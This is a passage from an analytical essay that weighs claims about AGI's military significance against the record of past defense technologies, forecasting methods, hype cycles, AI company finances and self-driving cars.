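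The reformers had a point about cost. The Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers and got 21, at about $2 billion each including development. They were also right that training matters, and Biddle's work on the Gulf War supports them. But they were wrong to expect complex weapons to fail in combat. The F-117 and the M1 tank, both of which they had criticized, did very well in that war.

### Drones in Ukraine

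In the spring of 2022, just as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the political scientist Antonio Calcara and four colleagues published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* in *International Security*. They argued that drones are slow and depend on radio links, and that a competent enemy can find and shoot them down like other aircraft. For a while the war seemed to prove them right. Ukraine's Turkish-built Bayraktar drones did well in the first weeks but much less well once Russia had organized its air defenses.

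The drones that came next were small and cheap, and they flew too low and in too many numbers for those defenses. In early 2025 Ukrainian officials estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. In January 2026 President Zelensky said drones accounted for more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed.

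These figures measure different things, and most come from a government with a stake in its drone industry. They may also be somewhat too high, because drones film their own hits while most artillery shells land unfilmed, and because drones often finish off vehicles that mines have already stopped. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team whose criticism Wirtz cites, estimated that only 43 percent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. Excluding targets that other weapons had already hit, the figure fell to single digits. Even if the official numbers are much too high, drones have become the main killer in the largest European war since 1945.

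It is less clear whether drones have created a new kind of war. Wirtz asks whether they will turn out to be a sort of moving minefield, or whether armies will fight for control of the low sky as they have long fought for control of the air above it. Either would extend an old form of warfare. He also thinks the most spectacular drone attacks, such as Ukraine's on bombers deep inside Russia in 2025, owed more to daring and ingenuity than to the drones. Lin reports critics who add that Ukraine's successes depend on Western intelligence, steady supplies and experienced operators, which drones alone do not provide.

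### What the successes shared

Most of these technologies produced an early, measurable improvement, and the military then used them repeatedly in conditions that could expose their faults. The failed programs usually lacked one or the other.

| Technology | What people could measure | Use under real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Range and miss distance | Many test flights, no nuclear war |
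| GPS | Error in meters | Daily since the early 1990s |
| Laser-guided bombs | Error in feet | Most American wars since 1972 |
| Stealth aircraft | Strength of the radar echo | Several wars since 1989 |
| Small drones | Hits, often on video | Daily in Ukraine |
| SDI's beam weapons | Power, at least a hundredfold short | None |
| Future Combat Systems | No test of the whole system | None |
| Igloo White | Trucks claimed, few wrecks found | Daily for years |

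The technologies that succeeded also had time to improve and organizations that wanted them. GPS took 22 years from the founding of its joint program office in 1973 to full operation. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. By contrast, the Army had never asked for DARPA's self-driving vehicle, and the Pentagon canceled it within a few years.

The US Army designed its pentomic division in the 1950s around equipment it did not have. Greenwood and Savage point out in *Technology and the Nature of War* that the division needed long-range radios that did not exist, artillery the Army could not afford, and transport planes the Air Force would not build. They also think Germany's wonder weapons failed partly because Nazi leaders never worked out how to use them, whereas American technology in the Second World War supported plans that officers had been refining for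 decades.

Igloo White is an awkward case because it had a working headquarters, billions of dollars and years of daily use, but no reliable measure of its results. The enemy's tape recordings could raise the Air Force's count of destroyed trucks. A measurement helps only if an opponent can't easily fake it, which is harder to ensure in war than on a test range.

Nuclear weapons don't fit the pattern well. Only two have been used in war, both by the United States, and the first was already powerful enough to destroy a city. An AGI advocate can fairly say that it would have been wrong to wait for years of repeated use before judging the bomb.

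Armies keep using and improving things that work, so repeated use and long refinement are partly results of success. Someone in 1977 could not have used them to pick GPS out of the Pentagon's other projects. Only early measurements were available in advance, and they could count against a weapon as well as for it, as physicists' measurements of SDI's lasers did.

A weapon that fails in one war may become important later. The Germans launched about 3,000 V-2s, but Vannevar Bush pointed out that each delivered only a ton of explosives, when a bomber raid could drop ten thousand tons. In 1945 the V-2 was an expensive disappointment. Within fifteen years, much larger rockets were carrying hydrogen bombs, so any tally of successes and failures depends on the year it is made.

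## How much can the record of past programs say about a new technology?

Reference class forecasting is a formal method for predicting a new case from past successes and failures. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases that resemble the new one, called the reference class, and finds the share that turned out a given way, called the base rate. The forecaster starts from the base rate, then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case.

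The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced reference class forecasting to a textbook on decision-making that he helped write in Israel in the 1970s, a story he retold in an interview featured in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023). Everyone on the team, including an expert on school curricula, guessed that the book would take about two more years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it in his own guess, and the book ended up taking eight years.

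*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) named the planning fallacy and turned the lesson into a procedure for correcting forecasts. DARPA sponsored the report six years before publishing its own plan, with target dates, for thinking machines. To illustrate the correction with invented numbers, suppose similar programs took 15 years on average, a manager promises 5, and such promises have had a correlation of only 0.3 with the actual times. The corrected forecast is 15 + 0.3 × (5 − 15), or 12 years. If managers' promises had no correlation with the actual times, the forecast would be 15 years.

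The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later adapted the method to public works, whose planners often misjudge how many people will use them. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. The method suits railways because there are many of them and everyone agrees on what a railway is, but AGI has no large set of past cases and no agreed definition.

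### Choosing the class

The base rate depends on which cases the forecaster puts in the reference class. Forecasters call disputes over this choice "reference class tennis", because each side can answer with a class of its own.

AGI skeptics who cite SDI group AGI with large defense programs, many of which were delivered late or not at all. Like those programs' backers, AGI's promoters ask for large sums and warn of a foreign rival. But an advocate can group AGI with computing technologies instead, and chips have improved for decades at a pace few other technologies have matched. Computing has also had disappointments, such as expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project.

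Another possible reference class is general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy and make other inventions possible. Horowitz and Kahn used this class when they argued that AGI's effects would come slowly. It can help estimate speed, but not the odds that a new technology will succeed, because people call something a general-purpose technology only after it has spread. CSET compares AI with past revolutions in military affairs, such as blitzkrieg and carrier aviation. These cases also leave out the failures, so they can show what successful revolutions needed but not how many promising technologies never became revolutions.

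Even a single method can give different forecasts, depending on the choices made in applying it. Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI used base rates from technological development in general. Its central estimates ranged from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending on what he counted as one attempt at the problem and how fast research was growing, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

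A narrow class of past programs resembles the new technology more closely but contains few examples. If one of four programs succeeded, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 1 to 81 percent. With 10 successes in 40 programs, it runs from about 13 to 41 percent. So the four programs that skeptics usually cite are too few to give a base rate, however someone judges each one.

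### Forty invented programs

An example with invented numbers shows how much discovering hype should change a forecast. Suppose 10 of 40 past programs transformed war. Knowing nothing else, a forecaster would give a new program in the same class a 25 percent chance of doing the same.

Now suppose that promoters had called 8 of the 10 successes and 27 of the 30 failures revolutionary. Of those 35 programs, 8 succeeded, so learning that promoters have called the new program revolutionary lowers its chance of success from 25 to 23 percent. The forecaster learns very little from the claim because promoters made it about 80 percent of the successes and 90 percent of the failures.

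Suppose also that independent tests had shown steady gains in 7 of the 10 successes and 3 of the 30 failures. Of the 10 programs with steady gains, 7 succeeded, so learning that the new program also has steady gains raises its chance of success to 70 percent.

The strength of a piece of evidence is how often it occurs among successes divided by how often it occurs among failures. This ratio is 0.89 for grand promises (80 percent to 90 percent) and 7 for steady gains (70 percent to 10 percent). Multiplying the odds of success by the ratio gives the new odds. The table shows the effect of picking a different reference class by keeping the same ratios and changing only the base rate.

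| Base rate | After learning of grand promises | After tests show steady gains | After tests show no steady gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 44% | 4% |
| 25% | 23% | 70% | 10% |
| 50% | 47% | 88% | 25% |

In this example, the choice of reference class affects the forecast far more than the hype does, and the tests affect it a great deal whichever class the forecaster starts from.

A skeptic can object to the first ratio. If promoters had made grand promises for only 4 of the 10 successes, such promises would cut the chance of success from 25 to 13 percent. Nobody seems to have counted how often promoters made such promises for real weapons that succeeded. The Pentagon exaggerated the results of guided bombs and the F-117, which succeeded, but those weapons already worked. SDI's promoters were describing weapons that did not exist, and promises of that kind may well be a worse sign.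 The tests also have to measure something an enemy can't fake, or steady gains would mean as little as Igloo White's count of trucks.

### O'Hanlon grades his own forecasts

Data on this subject are scarce, but Michael O'Hanlon's review of 1990s predictions provides some. In a 2000 book doubting the Revolution in Military Affairs, he forecast how far 29 kinds of military technology would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant gains of at most a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously could not even attempt. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon 2018) graded those forecasts.

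| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 moderate, 2 high (radar and missiles) |
| High | 8 | 7 moderate, 1 revolutionary (robotics) |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 revolutionary (computer hardware and software) |

Nineteen of the 29 forecasts held up, but none of the eight "high" forecasts did. Seven of those were too optimistic, including the ones for chemical and biological sensors, laser communications and nonlethal weapons, even though the forecaster had set out to counter the hype.

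Three of the 29 technologies, about 10 percent, turned out to be revolutionary. A skeptic could use that as the base rate for military technology. An advocate could reply that two of the three are computer hardware and software, which O'Hanlon had singled out in advance, and that the third, robotics, owes much of its progress to computing.

O'Hanlon based his forecasts on physics, the engineering literature and consultations with experts, including some at weapons laboratories, rather than on a count of past disappointments. He doubted that new sensors would make the oceans "transparent", as enthusiasts expected, because hardly any electromagnetic radiation gets through more than 100 to 200 meters of water. He also saw nothing in the trends for engines or armor to support the expectation that light vehicles would replace the Abrams tank. He thought the enthusiasts' main error was to assume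 that rockets and ground vehicles would improve about as fast as computer chips.

He graded himself using categories he calls subjective, and too early to include the war in Ukraine. In 2018 he still described drones and other robots as important in "niche areas". He also admits he missed how vulnerable computers would make modern forces to cyberattack, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. He found it hardest to foresee how several technologies would combine and how military organizations would respond to them. He thought AI might make the years from 2020 to 2040 more revolutionary than the two decades before.

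### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested more forecasters. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Philip Perconti its director. They collected predictions for about 2020 from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000. The sources were a magazine article, a think tank report, an Army study project, O'Hanlon's book and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti left out Krepinevich's 1992 assessment because it gave no date for its predictions.

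Ten senior Army scientists scored 81 statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and at least four of them judged each one. One statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. A statement counted as true if, anywhere in the world, a system like the one it described had passed its final tests, was for sale or was in use, even experimentally.

The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and forecasts about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. The gap between the two groups is probably not due to chance. If the groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would occur less than 4 percent of the time, even on the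 stricter of two ways of counting.

An earlier study by Richard Albright, which Kott and Perconti cite, found much the same in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and its capabilities were rising. This favors AGI forecasters if AI has a similar trend, but the 1980s forecasts for expert systems failed despite a steady trend in chips.

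Another study in their review found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead came true. It counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could miss by no more than six years. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for any predicted technology that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. These different standards probably explain much of the difference in results, and they suggest that forecasters are better at predicting what will exist than when it will arrive.

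The result has weaknesses. Many of the old statements were vague, and Kott and Perconti removed the original caveats, so the scientists had to guess what some statements meant. Kott and Perconti also ran a laboratory that depends on long-term research money, and they concluded that long-term forecasts can help officials spend it. Most importantly, as they acknowledge, they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone in the sample predicting them.

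Their scores also measure only whether a technology exists. They deliberately left out whether it was used in war, because a technology can be ready for years before anyone has a reason to use it. So the 0.76 is evidence about capability claims, not effect claims. Peters illustrates the difference. Kott and Perconti remark on the "uncanny accuracy" of some of the technology in his novel. But Elhefnawy (2018), in *Technological Hype and the Military Balance*, quotes Peters imagining American weapons in space that could destroy any aggressor's forces anywhere on the planet, paid for by the wealth of the information age. That hope has not come true.

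### How common is the hype cycle?

People who expect AI to disappoint and people who expect it to recover afterwards both rely on the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner has charted since the 1990s. In Gartner's version, a new technology reaches a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs to steady, productive use.

In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist checked the hype cycle against Gartner's own charts over the years, extending a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Many others spread without a crash, as cloud computing and social media did. Of the technologies that do fall into the trough, about six in ten do not recover. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also examined Gartner's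 databases and found inconsistencies among its reports.

However, a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies found that most did follow the hype cycle, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025). The disagreement is hard to settle because a technology's place on the cycle is a matter of judgment. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data are "vibe-based". The result also depends on when a study ends. AI fell into a trough in the 1970s and again around 1990, so a study that ended in 2005 could have listed it among the technologies that never recovered.

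If The Economist's figures are roughly right, about four in ten technologies recover from a crash in enthusiasm, so the cycle is a poor argument for either side. A crash would not mean that AI had failed, but recovery is too unlikely for a crash to count as a normal stage on the way to success.

### Railguns, airborne lasers and hypersonic missiles

Other American weapons besides the four programs were also oversold, and Lin collects the promises made for several of them. Navy officials called the railgun a "revolutionary leap" and a "transformational solution", and said it would have a range of more than 200 nautical miles. The Navy canceled it in 2021. In 2000, several years before the Navy's program began, O'Hanlon had judged that electric guns had only moderate prospects.

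Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said that the innovations that revolutionize military operations could be counted on one hand. She named the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip, and thought the airborne laser might belong with them, but the Pentagon retired it in 2011. Her list included only successes, so any technology she added to it would have looked promising.

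Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Manufacturers and officers have called them "game-changing", and Krepinevich, who had been careful about the claims of the 1990s, suggested they might send "shock waves" through the strategic balance. Russia has fired them at Ukraine. Lin writes that Ukraine has intercepted many and that the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

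These weapons disappointed in different ways. The railgun never became a usable weapon, the airborne laser worked in a test but had no sensible use in a war, and the hypersonic missile works but has so far changed little. All three would fail O'Hanlon's standard, which is whether a technology was revolutionary, but the hypersonic missile would meet Kott and Perconti's, which is whether it exists. A base rate for weapons programs therefore needs to specify which standard it uses.

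### What people remember

Lists like Lin's also depend on which cases people remember. Elhefnawy thinks the public forgets individual failed predictions but keeps a general impression of rapid change, so the next promise sounds plausible. Forgetting the failures makes technology look more successful than it has been.

Failed programs are also easier to remember than successful ones, which favors the skeptic. A successful technology becomes ordinary, and people stop calling it a revolution. O'Hanlon found no revolution in stealth or precision strike between 2000 and 2020 partly because both had arrived before 2000. Few people now mention GPS when they discuss military hype or military revolutions. Canceled programs, by contrast, leave behind auditors' reports and a well-known figure for the money wasted.

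The invented class of 40 programs has 30 failures and 10 successes. People who forgot 20 of the failures would remember 10 successes among 20 programs and honestly estimate the base rate at 50 percent. People who remembered every failure but had stopped noticing 6 of the successes would count 4 successes among 34 programs and, just as honestly, estimate it at 12 percent.

Drawing up a list of technologies before the results are in prevents hindsight from affecting which ones are included. O'Hanlon's list of 29 technologies and Kott and Perconti's five sources all date from before 2001, though Kott and Perconti chose the sources later. The four programs that skeptics cite against AGI were chosen in hindsight, because each is known for falling short.

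### Arguing from one case

Most officials reason from one or two cases they know well rather than from a reference class, and this tends to work worse. In *The outside view*, Collins cites a 2012 study of private equity investors by Dan Lovallo and colleagues, in which forecasts based on a broad reference class did better than those based on a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker.

The 1991 Gulf War became an analogy of this kind. Defense News' *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021) says that advocates of the Revolution in Military Affairs who had watched that war predicted that NATO air power would easily intimidate Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999, but NATO had to bomb for 78 days. The article also links such expectations to the decision to send only a small force into Iraq in 2003. Misjudgments of local politics also played a part, according to the article, and high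 hopes for the technology made them worse.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied a more famous case in *Analogies at War* (1992). When President Johnson's advisers decided in 1965 to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam, many of them had in mind the Korean War, in which the United States had saved South Korea by fighting. Khong argues that officials tend to pick analogies by surface resemblance and keep them despite contrary evidence.

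One official, George Ball, instead compared the American war to the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memo on why the United States in 1965 was not France in 1954. Many of the differences he listed were real, including much greater American military power, but they did not prevent a similar outcome. Similarly, when advocates answer the record of SDI by listing ways in which AI is different, a difference matters only if it removes a cause of the earlier failures.

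## Does it matter that frontier AI is sold to the public and not to one military buyer?

Private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, and sell it to anyone who will pay. Of all the differences between AI and the old defense programs, this one perhaps most plausibly removes a cause of the earlier failures. SDI and Future Combat Systems each had a single buyer that also judged the work, and nobody could try either product and then switch to another.

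More than a billion people use AI, and a subscriber who finds it useless can cancel at the end of the month. The company then sees the problem in its sales, even if its staff are too hopeful or too nervous to report it. Competition strengthens this check because customers can compare products. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was regaining momentum with new models and lower prices while growth slowed at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Congress, by contrast, had no second missile shield to compare with SDI. The check is weaker for people who use AI for free and for office workers whose employers chose the software.

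### What the companies earn and what the Pentagon spends

OpenAI took in $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, almost three times as much as in the same period a year earlier. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the same three months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). More than 11,900 of its customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million.

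| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $27 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Pentagon budget request for autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Most the Pentagon could pay four AI companies under contracts of July 2025 | $800 million | Life of the contracts |
| SDI | $30.4 billion | All years through fiscal 1993 |

The Pentagon figures are from 2025, and its spending has probably grown since. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so its spending on AI models was much smaller. SDI's dollars were worth more than twice as much as today's, but two companies now sell nearly as much in three months as SDI spent in about nine years.

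The four contracts went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for up to $200 million each. If Anthropic had collected the full amount in one year, it would have equaled about 0.25% of the company's sales at its October 2026 pace of $81 billion a year. Anthropic estimates that pace by scaling 28 days of usage payments and one month of subscription payments up to a year. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

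The companies are also spending far ahead of their income. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases that run as far as 2045, nearly all of it for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, which is 87 percent of a year's sales at the October pace. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it doesn't use the computers. OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", according to The Wall Street Journal (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Customers plainly want these products, but nobody knows yet whether they will pay enough to cover the cost of making them.

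Investment is weaker evidence than sales. Amazon and Alphabet both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), and both also rent it computers. Some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue, so their investment is partly a way of winning a customer.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government. The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which lets the Pentagon exclude it from military systems and contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation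 in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A company that made only armored vehicles could hardly have refused the Army in this way. While the dispute was still in the courts, Anthropic took in more from July to September than the $16.3 billion of the first half of the year.

The Pentagon still has more influence over AI companies than its share of their sales suggests. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports the same worry about lost revenue. Many large companies do some work for the military, which makes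 it awkward for them to use a supplier the Pentagon has labeled a risk.

The quarrel also shows that a country can have some of the world's best AI companies without getting their best models into its weapons, which matters to anyone who expects AGI to give the United States a military lead. The advocates' usual remedy is a government AGI project, which Aschenbrenner expects and the U.S.-China commission asked Congress to fund. Such a project would have one customer and a good deal of secrecy, two of the conditions that helped people oversell SDI.

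### Customers do not test forecasts

Companies that sell to the public exaggerate too. In the late 1990s the telephone company WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, promoted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of about 2,000-fold in three years. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic was doubling roughly every year, or growing eightfold in three years. Telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and much of it went unused for years. The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and WorldCom went bankrupt.

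Most people who paid for internet access in 1999 were getting something useful, and they kept paying after the crash. Their payments could not show that the claim about traffic was false, because the connection they bought was useful either way.

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI, what the spending would earn, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, according to the Reuters report *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. By December 4 the Nasdaq had not recovered.

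So far the fall is much milder than the dot-com crash. It also reflects a judgment about profits, so it is little evidence about what AI can do. A year earlier, Lindsay warned that AI was probably in the "mania phase" of a bubble, in the same essay that puts the odds of AGI near zero. The fall gives some support to his warning but none to his AGI estimate, since the internet survived a much worse crash.

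OpenAI also fell nearly 20 percent short of its internal projections for the quarter, and its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). So having paying customers does not prevent the planning fallacy. But it did make the error visible within months, while Future Combat Systems ran for six years before Gates moved to cancel its vehicles.

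A company that is raising money has reasons to promise a lot. Anthropic's prospectus describes a future in which millions of autonomous collaborators work on assignments that last for weeks (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Securities law limits such promises somewhat, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. But a vision of the future is hard to prove false in court. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that regulators have not ruled on its accuracy.

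One of the risks it lists is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lindsay complains that fear sells AI as well as hope does. That may apply here, but the company's lawyers would want the warning in any case, and many people with nothing to sell share the fear.

The larger gap in the commercial argument is that selling a useful tool doesn't show that a company can build AGI. Spreadsheets sold in enormous numbers because they saved accountants time, but they never became able to do an accountant's whole job. An AI company could likewise earn billions by speeding up a tenth of everyone's work. AGI in METR's sense, an AI that is expert at most non-physical work, has no customers yet, so no buyer has had the chance to reject it.

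### Self-driving cars

The driverless car is a commercial product with a long record of missed dates. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use one within five years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in a ride service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. None of this happened on time.

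In these years the self-driving developers had investors but hardly any passengers, so they resembled SDI more than a car maker. Of the three companies that Hasik thought might beat the defense contractors to a self-driving truck, two soon pulled back. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen shut theirs in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

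Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept going. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By May 2024 it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and by November 2026 more than half a million. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo chose the cities and roads, which may make the comparison look better, but the gap is too big for that to explain all of it.

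On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of the company's cars drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept serving city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

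Early forecasts of driverless cars were unreliable even though private money funded the work. That funding let several companies try and fail at their own expense, and passengers then paid to ride with the one whose cars worked. Claims that AGI is near are more like Brin's 2012 forecast than Waymo's ride count. But a skeptic who concluded from the missed dates that driverless taxis would never come would have been wrong.

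### Commerce and war

Lindsay's 2023 article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, grants that commercial AI works and explains why its success "may be a poor guide" to war. He describes today's AI as a prediction machine that fills in missing information, such as the object in a photograph or the next word in a sentence. As prediction gets easier, data and judgment become more valuable. By judgment he means deciding what to predict and what to do with the answer. A program may estimate a 70 percent chance that a truck carries missiles, but someone has to decide how much danger to people nearby is acceptable.

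Institutions that people rarely notice give businesses their data and judgment. Online shops record every sale in a standard format, courts enforce contracts, and managers mostly agree that they want to make money. Millions of customers do much the same thing every day, so a program that makes a mistake soon gets another try. In war the enemy hides and lies, and no court can make him stop. Major wars are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from. Lindsay adds that a war's outbreak is evidence that somebody misjudged the balance of power, since otherwise both sides would have preferred a deal to fighting.

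He then checks whether war meets each of eight conditions that favor machine learning, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017.

| Machine learning does best when | In war, according to Lindsay |
|---|---|
| Clear inputs lead to clear outputs | Hundreds of factors interact |
| Large sets of digital examples exist | Each war is different, and exercises leave out the surprises |
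| Goals are clear and feedback is quick | Goals are vague and disputed, and they change |
| The task needs no long reasoning or common sense | Command depends on both |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Officers must justify decisions, sometimes in court |
| Some errors are tolerable | Often true, but not for nuclear weapons or a hostage rescue |
| The pattern changes slowly | Both sides keep adapting |
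| The task needs no dexterity or mobility | Fighting is physical work |

Some of these rows describe the machine learning of 2017 more than they describe war. Today's models follow long chains of reasoning in mathematics and programming, so the fourth condition limits them less than it did. Lindsay's remark that a ride service still needs a human driver's judgment in crowded streets is also outdated. But the rows on changing patterns and disputed goals concern the enemy and politics, which a better model does not change. Lindsay notes that if AI speeds up war, the pattern will change faster, which will undermine one of the conditions AI needs.

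Waymo's trouble on the freeway fits Lindsay's argument. The cars did well for millions of miles in which other drivers mostly followed the rules, but went wrong when workers and police changed the rules for one stretch of road. Nobody was trying to fool the cars the way an enemy would. Lindsay expects opponents to corrupt the data that AI depends on and to move the fighting to places the systems weren't trained for.

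Lindsay expects military AI to do best where the military most resembles a business, in logistics, personnel, medicine and some intelligence work. Past and current uses support this, from the Navy's ship readiness program in 1987 to the logistics and budgeting that Maven now handles. Lin describes an Air Force system called PANDA that monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which parts will fail. He also describes a recognition system trained on how people walk. A squad of Marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree, and turning somersaults for more than 1,000 feet. That test is several years old, and a newer model might well detect a Marine in a box, but the Marines would also find other ways to evade it.

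Two of Lin's other examples are harder for Lindsay to explain. AI now helps warning satellites detect faint missile launches. On one type of fighter, it identifies enemy radars faster and more accurately than older equipment did. Both are military tasks involving an enemy, though the signals follow physical laws and the Air Force can collect them in peacetime.

Ukraine is the strongest counterexample. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in late 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. This is the kind of data that Lindsay says war lacks. For a small task like steering a drone into a vehicle, a long war can supply examples and repeated trials almost as commerce does. But the footage comes from one war, whose tactics change every few months, and it would probably help much less with a naval battle near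 Taiwan.

If Lindsay is right, the commercial success of AI removes much of the doubt about its capability but little of the doubt about its effect. His argument gives no reason to think that AI will fail at office work, software or research, which have data and fairly stable rules and make up most of what AGI would have to do by METR's definition. It does give a reason to doubt that the same system would command a war as well as it runs a company.

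An advocate can reply that wars depend on work done far from the battlefield. Weapons laboratories and factories are as orderly as any business, so AGI could change the balance of power by designing and building better weapons, even if it never understood an enemy general. Lindsay's conditions are not a reason to doubt this argument, though the enemy's countermeasures might be.

### Defense start-ups

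Some newer companies are trying to bring commercial habits into the Pentagon's market. Lin contrasts them with traditional contractors, who prefer "cost-plus" contracts, under which the government covers the costs and adds a fee, so a contractor loses little when a project runs late. The start-ups spend investors' money first, and the investors lose it if the product fails. They offer a basic working product and promise to improve it with software updates in weeks instead of years.

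This fixes only part of the problem. The start-up risks its own money, but it usually still has one main customer, and it cannot let a million people try its weapon. The idea is also not entirely new. The contractors for the pilot's associate put in their own money too, and that project still fell short. Lin thinks the start-ups' method is unproven for major programs, because it depends on quick updates, and military certification, secrecy and operational testing all slow those down.

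The start-ups' case also rests on a distinction between physical technologies, which Lin calls "artifactual", and "architectural" ones, which organize existing equipment. Physics limits what an artifactual technology such as a laser or a rail gun can do. Lin's example of an architectural technology is the shipping container, which changed the whole business of moving goods because ships, cranes and trucks could all handle the same steel box. The start-ups' supporters class AI as architectural, which would explain how it might improve faster than SDI's lasers did.

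Lin's distinction between software and physical technologies is less clear than it sounds, as he acknowledges. Frontier AI is software, but Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is mostly for computers and the buildings and power they need, and in November investors were worried about whether companies could build data centers fast enough. Lin lists Future Combat Systems among the physical technologies, but the Army designed it around a network, which also ran late.

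## Can progress in AI be checked in a way that defense promises could not?

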